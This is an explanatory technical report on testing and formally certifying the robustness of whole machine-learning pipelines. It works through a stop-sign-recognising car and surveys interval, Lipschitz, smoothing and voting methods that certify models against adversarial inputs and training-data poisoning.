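# Testing and Certifying the Robustness of Whole Machine-Learning Pipelines

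## What a machine-learning pipeline is and what a robustness claim says

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps that turns data into a working program. People gather data, prepare it, train a model on it, export the model to the computer that will run it, and connect its outputs to a larger system such as a car or a patient monitor. Robustness means keeping to a stated acceptable behaviour when the inputs, the data or the operating conditions change in a stated way. Most research on robustness concerns the trained model alone. It grew out of the discovery that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

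### The stages, in a car that has to stop

A car that must stop at stop signs might use a machine-learning pipeline to recognize them. The pipeline starts with road photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around every sign and labeled it. A preparation script removes damaged files, shrinks each picture to the network's fixed input size, and rescales the pixel values. Training then adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs on these pictures match the labels. An export step converts the weights into a program for the car's computer, usually storing them with less precision than in training.

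On the road, the camera delivers many frames a second. Another piece of resizing code shrinks each frame, the network detects the sign, and a tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and estimates its distance. The planner works out where the car should stop, and the brake controller turns the plan into pressure on the discs.

Each of these steps is a stage, meaning a step whose input and output one can state. Published lists of stages tend to end before the brakes. The list in *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, runs from data collection through preprocessing, training and validation to deployment and monitoring. Many teams keep such a list in software. The tool DVC (Data Version Control) keeps a file that lists each stage's command, inputs, settings and outputs. As *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes,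 DVC skips a stage on the next run unless its entry in the file, or one of its declared inputs or settings, has changed. If a script also reads a label file that nobody declared, a change to that file does not make DVC rerun the stage.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call the data-preparation software the most fragile in the pipeline. It relies on unstated assumptions about the data, and programmers often treat it as throwaway glue code and barely test it. Its mistakes are hard to notice because the result still looks plausible. Suppose the car's script drops every night-time picture because their timestamps are in another format. Training still finishes, and the network's score looks fine because the same script also dropped the night-time pictures from the test set.

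### The chain as a composition of functions

With inputs and outputs stated, the pipeline becomes a composition of functions. The part that runs before the car leaves the factory is

θ = train(prepare(D), s)  and  f = export(θ),

where D is the raw labelled data, s the training settings (including the random seed), θ the resulting weights and f the program on the car's computer. The part that runs on the road at time t is

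b(t) = brake(plan(track(f(resize(x(t))), m(t)))),

where x(t) is the camera frame, m(t) the tracker's record of earlier frames and b(t) the braking. Braking changes where the car is, and so changes the next frame:

w(t+1) = move(w(t), b(t))  and  x(t+1) = camera(w(t+1)),

with w(t) standing for the state of the world: the car's position and speed, the sign, the weather. A system like this, whose actions change what its sensors pick up next, is a closed loop.

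A typical model-level result concerns a small piece of this. For a resized frame z, the result is that the network with weights θ gives every z′ within distance ε of z the same class as z. Only z′ varies. The data D, the settings s and hence the weights θ stay fixed, so the result no longer applies once the team retrains. The result also assumes that export is perfect, although the running program rounds its numbers. It covers a single frame with no memory, and it leaves out the tracker, planner, brakes and road. A system-level result, such as "the car stops before the line", has to let most of these vary.

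What a robustness guarantee covers can also depend on where in the pipeline the change is applied. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool that translates specifications for nine verification programs, notes that inputs are usually normalised at run time, outside the network, and that the standard specification language VNN-LIB does not define this step. Suppose the car's software divides each pixel value by 255 and then by 0.25, a plausible figure for the spread of the training pictures. A guarantee for changes up to 0.03 covers about eight grey levels if it refers to the picture after the first division, but only about two if it refers to the picture after both.

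Neither kind of result implies the other. The network may miss the stop sign in one frame, yet the car stops because the tracker carries the sign over from earlier frames. Or the network may be perfectly stable under pixel changes, yet the car crosses the stop line because the planner received the distance too late. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) observe that people rarely use models in isolation, and they call whether a robust model makes the larger system safe a "relatively unexplored question". They think it can, but the question is as much empirical as mathematical, and controlled experiments with stop signs have since begun to address it.

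### The parts of a robustness claim

A claim that a system is robust can be checked only if it specifies what is assessed, which changes are allowed, which behaviour is acceptable and what result would be good enough. The table gives these four parts for the car, with invented numbers.

| Part of the claim | Model-level version | System-level version |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | The sign classifier with one fixed set of weights | The complete car with one software release |
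| Allowed changes | Up to 8 grey levels on every pixel | Daylight, wet or dry road, speeds up to 50 km/h, signs up to a third covered |
| Acceptable behaviour | The class stays "stop sign" | The car comes to rest before the line |
| Acceptance criterion | Proof succeeds for at least 60% of test pictures | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, at 95% confidence |

When the changes may come from an attacker, the second row becomes a threat model, which also covers what the attacker knows and can do. Researchers usually allow any input within a small distance ε of the original, a set called a ball. Mangal and colleagues report two complaints about this choice. One is that it is too weak, since real attackers need not keep their changes small (a sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a large amount). The other is that it is too strong, since it gives the attacker control over every pixel,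 which someone standing at the roadside does not have. They defend the ball as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model that fails even on these small changes is unfit for security-critical use.

In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) worked through a complete claim that a malware detector was robust against attackers who alter the performance data it receives. The model had to catch more than 95% of altered malware samples (a recall above 0.95), but it caught none. They assessed the training data and the training process separately. The data passed, with no sign of poisoning, which is the planting of training examples to change the model. The process failed because it included neither of the two strengthening techniques that the claim required. The detector therefore received three separate verdicts, and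 the clean data had no bearing on whether it could withstand the attack. They left open how to combine verdicts along a pipeline of several components.

### Testing, verification, certificates and approval

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and checking the results. It can expose a failure, but finding none doesn't rule out failures in untried cases. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a picture of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, which uses the slope of the network's error to steer the picture towards a misclassification, took 200 steps from each of 10 random starts within the allowed changes, and the network still answered "eight". An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network answer "two".

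Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds in every allowed case. A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound. They explain that completeness is rarer because, by Rice's theorem, no automatic tool can correctly decide for every program whether it is correct. Toolmakers must therefore give up full automation, generality, or completeness.

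A neural network without loops is simple enough that a method can be both sound and complete, but such a method can be slow. The most common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes on its input when positive and outputs zero otherwise. A complete solver can split each undecided neuron into its "on" and "off" cases and solve an easy problem for every combination, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, an early solver of this type, needed hours on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and in one case over two days. Incomplete methods are much faster but sometimes return "unknown" for a property that is true.

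The word "certified" has two unrelated uses in this field. The first refers to a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change alters the output. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood of that input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and that a certificate also covers. The second use refers to official approval by an institution. In the traditional scheme that Anisetti and colleagues describe, an authority specifies a property, a target and a procedure for collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory carries out the procedure, and the result may support a certificate in the legal or commercial sense. Neither kind of certification implies the other, so a regulator may approve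 a car whose networks have no robustness certificates or reject one whose networks have excellent ones.

### Three ways to guarantee a model's answer

Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound through each operation of the network, so that the final bounds enclose every possible result. For a layer that multiplies by weights and adds constants, Gowal and colleagues track the midpoint and half-width of each interval. They pass the midpoint through the layer as usual and multiply the half-width by the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, they apply the function to both ends of the interval.

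A small network from the lecture slides of Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, serves to show this. Two of its neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 4  and  h₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3,

each followed by a ReLU. Let h₁ be the score for "stop sign" and h₂ the score for "speed limit", so that the answer is "stop sign" as long as the margin h₁ − h₂ stays above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the scores are 5 and 3.5, and the margin is 1.5.

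If each input can move by up to 0.25, the half-width of h₁ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives the interval [4.5, 5.5]. The half-width of h₂ is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, which gives [3.25, 3.75]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The margin is at least 4.5 − 3.75 = 0.75, which proves that the answer is "stop sign" for every allowed input.

If each input can instead move by 0.5, then h₁ lies in [4, 6], h₂ lies in [3, 4], and the lower bound on the margin is 4 − 4 = 0. This bound doesn't rule out a tie, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Subtracting the formulas gives a margin of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which never falls below 1 on these inputs. The method missed this because it paired the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single input produces together. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and in deep networks the looseness in the bounds accumulates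 from layer to layer.

Interval arithmetic is attractive because bounding a network's outputs takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training objective, which produced networks for which the bounds were tight. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images without a verified correct answer fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% under the best earlier method. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the share was still 67.96%. Interval arithmetic can also bound the training computation itself, with intervals around the data and weights.

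The Lipschitz check uses a single number for the network's sensitivity. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L times r. For ordinary straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues give the rule that the answer cannot change within radius ε if

margin > √2 · L · ε.

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls while its rival rises. For the two-neuron network, L is √2.5, or about 1.58, and the margin of 1.5 guarantees a radius of 1.5/(√2 × 1.58), or about 0.67. The true distance to the nearest input with a different answer is about 2.12, so this method is also sound but conservative.

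A large margin alone does not ensure robustness. Brau and colleagues show a standard image network whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a network built to have L = 1 guarantees a radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the L = 1 design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap between that assumption and the floating-point arithmetic used in practice.

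Lipschitz constants multiply when functions follow one another, so the check can extend from the camera through steps such as resizing. It cannot extend all the way to the brakes, because the multiplication fails at the first hard decision. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier's scores can have a Lipschitz constant but its final choice of class cannot, because the choice jumps at the boundary, and a planner that either brakes or does not brake jumps in the same way.

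Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and define a new one, whose answer is the class that the original gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the top class has probability p, greater than one half, the new classifier's answer is constant within the radius

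R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The proof asks which original classifier, among all those with the same p, would suffer most from a shift of the input. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for it the probability of the top class falls to one half exactly when the shift reaches R.

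Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per picture and gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, compared with 67% ordinary accuracy for the same classifier. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run that one. On the hardware of the time, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres.

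### What a run of clean trials rules out

If all n noisy copies agree, p is high, but n samples are not enough to establish that it is 1. The same reasoning applied to test drives gives the zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with a run of trials with no failures.

Let q be the unknown chance that the car fails to stop on one approach. If approaches are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, one rules out every q for which such a clean run would have had a probability below 5%. The largest rate that survives satisfies

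(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Thirty clean approaches cannot rule out failure rates up to about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Three hundred lower that upper bound to 1%, and showing that a system meets the table's criterion of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean approaches. At 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9. Cohen and colleagues found the same limit in smoothing. When 100,000 samples all agree, the formula certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

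Medical statisticians use the bound for side effects that a trial did not detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events. How thorough were the methods for detecting them? How many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? Both questions apply to the car. A log that records only collisions will miss a stop half a metre beyond the line. Independence between trials is harder to achieve, since thirty approaches to one junction on one sunny afternoon are almost one trial repeated. Strictly, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions from which the trials came and to the software release used in them.

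### Where verification of the whole chain stood

For ordinary software, engineers have come much closer to covering a whole chain. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers combine tools to do this. Frama-C proves that individual functions in the source code meet their specifications, assuming that certain errors never occur while the program runs. Astrée proves the absence of those errors for the whole program. CompCert, a mathematically verified compiler, then ensures that the machine code behaves as the source code does. Each guarantee supplies an assumption on which another depends. Under the aviation standard, a result about source code counts for the machine code only if the compilation is covered too.

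Urban and Miné wrote in 2021 that the field was "still far away" from verifying the entire machine-learning pipeline, which they consider necessary for safety-critical use. The large majority of the methods they reviewed apply to trained networks. Work on training focused almost entirely on making models robust to changed inputs, and they found only one published framework and one unpublished analysis for data preparation.

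Much of the work on robustness still focuses on the trained network. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest, the tools receive a network file and a specification in standard formats (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A neighbouring field also concentrates on the trained model. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) surveys cryptographic methods for proving that someone carried out a computation as claimed without revealing the data, and counts twelve works on running the model, four on training and two on data and preprocessing.

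Proof is also only one kind of evidence. This report covers proofs first, then controlled experiments, stress tests, simulation, records from systems in use, and safety arguments with official approval. Each is judged by what it can show about the whole pipeline.

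## Proofs that cover the training data

The proofs described so far do not apply to the weights that slightly different training data would have produced. Attackers may change the data by planting or altering examples, particularly when a team collects it from the internet. Most large datasets also contain honest mistakes, such as wrong labels and missing values. A proof that covers the training data has to hold for every network that any of these variations in the data would have produced.

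### Training and prediction as one function

Let P = prepare(D) be the prepared training set, which is what the training code reads. Training turns P into weights, and the weights turn a test input x into a class. Together they form one function with two inputs:

F(P, x) = the class that the network with weights train(P, s) gives to x.

Certifying this function at a particular P and x means proving that

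F(P′, x′) = y  for every P′ in 𝒫 and every x′ in S,

where y is the correct class, 𝒫 is a stated family of possible training sets and S is a stated set of inputs around x. If S contains only x, the proof covers data poisoning alone. A larger S adds changes at test time, so the proof can also cover a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants training examples that teach the network to respond to a trigger, say a yellow sticker, and later puts the sticker on a real sign.

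Retraining for every P′ is rarely possible. If any one of 1,000 two-class labels may be wrong, 1,000 extra training runs cover every case. If any ten may be wrong, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. If pixel values may vary continuously, there are infinitely many P′.

### FullCert, step by step

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes the first method that certifies F with certainty, rather than with high probability, against changes to both the training data and the test input. The method extends interval bound propagation from a single prediction to the whole training process.

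The method represents a family of datasets by replacing every feature of every training example (every pixel, for instance) with an interval from ε below to ε above its recorded value. The labels stay fixed. Training then runs as usual, but with intervals in place of single numbers. In the forward pass, the program bounds the network's scores. After the first update the weights are intervals too, so the program has to multiply intervals by intervals, which is unnecessary when proving something about a finished network. In the backward pass, it applies the chain rule layer by layer to get an interval for the gradient of each weight. It then multiplies this interval by the step size and subtracts the result from the weight's interval.

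After the last update, the program has a box of weights that contains every set of weights that training on any dataset in the family could reach, and usually many that no dataset would produce. To certify a prediction, the program widens the test input to an interval and passes it through the network, with all the weights as intervals. If every possible output gives the correct class, the certificate holds.

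A model with a single weight can show this. The model is y = θx, trained on one example with input x and target 1. The loss is ½(θx − 1)², so its gradient with respect to θ is (θx − 1)x. The weight θ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and x may lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1].

At θ = 0 the gradient is −x, which lies in [−1.1, −0.9]. The first update therefore puts θ in [0.09, 0.11], and this interval is exact. The second update goes as follows:

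- θx lies in [0.081, 0.121]
- θx − 1 lies in [−0.919, −0.879]
- (θx − 1)x lies in [−1.011, −0.791]
- the new θ lies in [0.09 + 0.079, 0.11 + 0.101] = [0.169, 0.211]

Working out the two updates by hand gives θ = 0.2x − 0.01x³. This rises with x, so the true range is [0.173, 0.207], and the enclosure is about 24% too wide. As in the two-neuron network, the excess comes from combining values that cannot occur together. Reaching the upper end, 0.211, requires x = 1.1 in the first update, x = 0.9 in the error, and x = 1.1 in the multiplication.

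If the test input may also lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], the computed bounds on the output are [0.152, 0.232]. These bounds certify that the output stays above 0.15, but not that it stays above 0.155, although that is also true.

The gap widens with every update. In this example, the width w of the interval follows the rule

w(t+1) = 1.099 · w(t) + 0.02

for at least the first ten updates. After ten, the computed interval is [0.495, 0.813], while the true range is [0.634, 0.659]. The true range has become narrower since the second update, because training pulls every version of the model towards a good fit. The enclosure has grown to more than twelve times the true width.

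In ordinary training, a weight that is too high receives a gradient that pushes it down. Interval subtraction loses this connection because it combines the highest weight with the gradient that would push it higher. Lorenz and colleagues show that the half-width of a weight's interval after an update equals the old half-width plus the step size times the half-width of the gradient, so the interval can never shrink. They also show, for a simplified convex problem, that training starts to diverge once the box formed by the weight intervals contains the optimum. They recommend few updates and small steps, although smaller steps usually mean more updates. In their tests, however, certified accuracy varied only between 71% and 75% for step sizes from 0.01 to 10.

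They tested the method on two small two-class problems. Two-Moons is a synthetic set of points in the plane that form two interleaving half circles, and MNIST 1/7 contains only the handwritten ones and sevens. Training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons with ε = 0.001, and 60% on MNIST 1/7 with ε = 0.0001, with the same ε for the test input. On either problem, a program that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time, however the training data were poisoned. The permitted changes are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

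Certified accuracy falls quickly as the allowed changes get larger. In separate runs with two-layer networks on Two-Moons, it averaged 82% at ε = 0.001, 72% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.1. Starting from a network already trained on 100 clean examples raised certified accuracy, but the proof did not cover that earlier training. The computation is still practical, with 100 passes over the Two-Moons data taking 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for normal training. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which the implementation's floating-point numbers do not provide.

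### Limits on how many examples change

FullCert allows a small change to every training example at once, but an attacker is more likely to control a few examples and change them a lot. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the reachable weights, but uses three threat models that limit the number of affected examples, n. The first allows bounded changes to the features, labels or both of up to n examples, the second allows the removal of up to n examples, and the third allows the replacement of up to n examples with arbitrary new ones.

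The program applies the limit when it averages the gradients of a batch, the group of examples that training uses for one update. Suppose four examples have the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 for some weight, and one example may be missing. The average is lowest without the 6, at (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, and highest without the 1, at (2 + 3 + 6)/3 ≈ 3.67. The program computes these bounds for each weight separately. The bounds are sound but loose, because in reality the same example is missing for every weight, and the worst missing example for one weight is seldom the worst for another.

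To cover replacement, the training code has to clip every gradient entry to the range from −κ to κ, so that n new examples can add at most nκ to each entry of the sum. Otherwise a new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, and no finite interval would contain the result. The certificate applies only to networks trained with this clipping. All certificates from the method also assume that the order of the examples, the initial weights and the training settings are the same for every dataset in the family.

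Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision the intervals lose. They trained a model with ten weights on 128 two-moons data points and allowed for one flipped label, a problem small enough to retrain for every possible flip and compare. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7. An exact method, which wrote the entire training run as one optimization problem, took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3. For every weight, some label flip reached each end of the exact interval, so the total width from interval arithmetic was about 22 times larger than necessary.

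The quick intervals can still be useful with more data and fewer updates. In a medical test, researchers took a network trained to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones and retrained only its last layer, to add a rare condition called drusen. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed drusen, and these scans could be poisoned. When only the labels were wrong, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, were mislabelled. Changing the pixels of about 500 scans by slightly more than 0.02 was enough to cancel the guaranteed benefit of retraining.

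They also bounded the steering angles that a driving network would predict after retraining on a video with difficult lighting, when up to 300 of the recorded angles might each be off by a small amount. This result is the closest of these to the behaviour of a car, but it is still a model-level result because it bounds the predicted angle for a given frame and does not cover closed-loop driving. In both tests, they assumed that the earlier training data, which produced most of the weights, was clean.

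### Exact answers for small models

When an interval method returns "unknown", the data may be vulnerable, or the bounds may be too loose. Only a complete method can tell which, but computing an exact answer can be computationally hard. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that determining how many label changes a prediction can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers.

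*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first sound and complete certification method for ordinary gradient-based training. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In this one, each training example has a variable, 0 or 1, that indicates whether it is poisoned. Constraints exactly reproduce every forward pass, gradient and update, and then the predictions on the test set. The solver searches for the poisoning that causes the most test errors. Every candidate it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also maintains an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, which is a valid certificate at any point in the search. If the strongest attack found reaches that limit, its damage is the exact worst case.

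The experiments used models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On 100 two-moons points, with a one-hour time limit, the solver found the exact worst case only for up to five flipped labels, which can be chosen in about 75 million ways. For six or more flips, it still returned a sound bound on the worst case. The earlier incomplete methods certified none of the test points in any of these experiments, partly because each example has so much influence in such small datasets. In one run on medical data, the solver found that changes to 50 of 320 target values could make the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

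Exact certification is far from feasible for the stop-sign network, which has perhaps millions of weights. For now, its practical use is as a reference for judging how much of a failed proof is due to the method and how much to the data.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k groups, trains one network on each, and combines their predictions by vote. An inserted or deleted example affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. This holds whatever the example contains and however the networks are trained, so the proof doesn't require analysing training.

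Each example's group must depend only on that example. If pictures were grouped by their position in the file, inserting one picture would shift all the later ones into other groups. In the image experiments, the program therefore adds up a picture's pixel values, divides the sum by k, and uses the remainder as the group number. With k = 50, a picture whose pixels sum to 1,234,567 goes to group 17. Training on the same group must also always produce the same weights, so the program first sorts the pictures and fixes the random seed.

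Suppose that 38 of 50 networks answer "stop sign" and 12 answer "speed limit". Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the rival, so it reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 12 changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer is safe. After 13 it is 25 to 25, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. The method gives ties to the class with the lower number in the list of classes. The certified number of insertions and deletions is

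⌊(38 − 12 − t)/2⌋,

where t is 0 if a tie goes to "stop sign" and 1 if it goes to "speed limit", and the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 13 in the first case and 12 in the second. Without a fixed rule, the certificate could not count on winning a tie. Altering a picture counts as two changes, since it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another group. The answer is therefore safe against six altered pictures in either case.

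The guarantee also applies when a developer has only a dataset that may already be poisoned. If that dataset differs from the clean one by no more than the certified number of insertions and deletions, the networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on a German collection of 39,209 traffic-sign pictures in 43 classes. With 50 groups, the vote was right on 89.2% of test pictures, although the individual networks were right on only 73.9%. The method correctly classified at least half of the test pictures and certified them against 20 insertions or deletions, equivalent to ten altered pictures. Training took about 2.6 minutes per group, or just over two hours on one graphics processor. With 100 groups, each network had too few training pictures, so accuracy fell to 55.9% and the certified number for half of the test pictures fell to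 4. Adding groups raises the highest possible certificate, which is k/2, but makes each network less accurate.

If only labels can be wrong, the networks can share what they learn from the unlabelled pictures. With 400 groups, a version of the method that does this certified half of the traffic-sign pictures against 176 wrong labels, at 95.8% accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues compared their interval method with this kind of voting on label errors in MNIST. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested, but it needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds.

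*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several networks, assigned by a fixed scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably and the training set has N, no method can tolerate more than some constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples. Voting with that learner comes within a constant factor of this limit, so if the conjecture holds, there may be little room for fundamentally better methods. The conjecture also implies that tasks that take a lot of data to learn are hard to protect.

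Voting certificates hold for one fixed test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains when they also help against backdoors. For a sign that carries the yellow sticker, the certificate guarantees that the poisoned networks classify it as clean networks would. The guarantee defeats the attack only if the sticker does not already fool the clean networks.

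### Random samples and random noise

A related family of methods trains each voter on a random sample of the data. Suppose 10 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each network trains on 100 examples drawn at random, with repetition allowed. The chance that a sample contains no poisoned example is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Poisoning can therefore change the answers of at most about 9.5% of the networks. If there are two classes and the winner would get more than about 59.5% of the votes without poisoning, it still wins with poisoning.

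This argument provides no guarantee for a sample that contains even one poisoned example. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) improves on it by adding a second layer of randomness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes the procedure as drawing a random sample and then replacing some of the feature values and labels at random. If the attacker changed only a few pixels, the noise often hides the difference, so even a sample with poisoned examples retains part of the guarantee. The test input receives the same noise, which allows a joint certificate for poisoned training data and a trigger on the test input. This applies randomized smoothing to the pair (P, x) instead of to x alone.

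As in randomized smoothing, the certificate relies on an estimate, typically from 1,000 or more networks, so it can be wrong even if every assumption holds. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of error, then on average at most one in 1,000 will be false. The original method also requires features with a limited set of values, such as black and white pixels, and it counts how many features an attacker changes, but not how much they change.

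Rose and Oprea remove several of these restrictions. Their method allows separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the size of each change, the labels and the test input, and it works with several kinds of noise. On handwritten ones and sevens, with 2% of the training pictures poisoned and a trigger at test time, certified accuracy was above 45%. The certified accuracy of an earlier method that adds noise without sampling fell to zero at a far lower share of poisoned pictures. With only two classes, though, always giving the same answer would score higher than 45%. The experiments used 10,000 networks for each handwritten-digit problem and 1,000 for each problem with colour photographs.

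The methods cover different attacks, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. When Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, each did well on the kind of change it was designed for but not on the other kind.

| Method | Changes covered | Model that has to run | Type of guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | Tiny changes to all training features and the test input | One ordinary network | Deterministic | About 5 to 15 times the normal training time |
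| Abstract Gradient Training | Limited number of examples altered, removed or replaced | One network, with clipped gradients in case of replacement | Deterministic, for one seed and data order | Usually less than one or two extra training runs |
| Exact mixed-integer method | Limited number of examples altered or replaced | One linear model | Deterministic and complete, for one seed and data order | Up to an hour or more for about 100 examples |
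| Deep Partition Aggregation | Any insertions and deletions, up to a number | A vote of tens to thousands of networks | Deterministic | Training and running every network |
| BagFlip | A few features or labels in a share of the examples, and in the test input | A vote of about 1,000 networks on noisy data | Holds with high probability | Training and running every network |

The third column matters for the car. The interval methods certify a network that the car could run unchanged, but their guarantees are weak. Voting gives guarantees against arbitrary planted pictures, but the car would have to run at least 50 networks on every frame. Like randomized smoothing, this would add computing time while the car is driving.

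### Honest errors as many possible datasets

The same mathematics applies when there is no attacker but some values in the training data are missing or doubtful. Several datasets are then compatible with what the developer knows. In *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) call these datasets "possible worlds", a term from database theory. They call a prediction certain if training on every possible world would lead to the same answer. Such a prediction may still be wrong, but better data cleaning could not change it.

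If N records each have M candidate values, there are up to M^N worlds, so twenty records with five candidates each can give about 95 trillion. For a general training method, the only known approach is to try them all. Karlaš and colleagues found a shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training examples and assign a new input the majority class among the K closest.

With two classes, checking one extreme world for each answer is enough. Suppose K = 1 and there are three training examples. One "stop sign" example lies at distance 2 or 5 from the test input, depending on its missing value, and another lies at distance 3. The only "speed limit" example lies at distance 4 or 6. In the worst world for "stop sign", the stop sign examples are as far away as possible, at 5 and 3, and the speed limit example is as close as possible, at 4. The closest example is still a stop sign,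 so the answer is certain to be "stop sign" in all four worlds. Checking a prediction this way takes time proportional to N · M instead of M^N.

When different worlds give different answers, a second algorithm counts how many worlds give each one. Karlaš and colleagues use these counts to decide which record a person should correct next. The person can stop once every prediction on a set of validation examples is certain, because further corrections would not change those predictions. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that the true value is always among the candidates. The guarantee does not hold if, for example, a sensor recorded miles and every candidate is a plausible number of kilometres.

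Models with weights need a description of many datasets at once, and Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, replace intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope is a shape that one describes by a centre and a sum of uncertain terms, where several quantities can share the same term. This preserves the connections that intervals lose. In the one-weight example, write x = 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. After the first update, θ = 0.1 + 0.01e. After the second,

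θ = 0.19 + 0.017e − 0.0003e² − 0.00001e³.

Every occurrence of x now refers to the same e, so this expression gives exactly the true range. The difficulty is that higher powers of e appear with every update, and the number of terms grows exponentially. The remedy is to replace the small higher-order terms with one new unknown of the right size:

θ = 0.18985 + 0.017e + 0.00016e′,

with e′ also between −1 and 1. The result is [0.1727, 0.2070], which is only 1% wider than the true range, compared with 24% for intervals.

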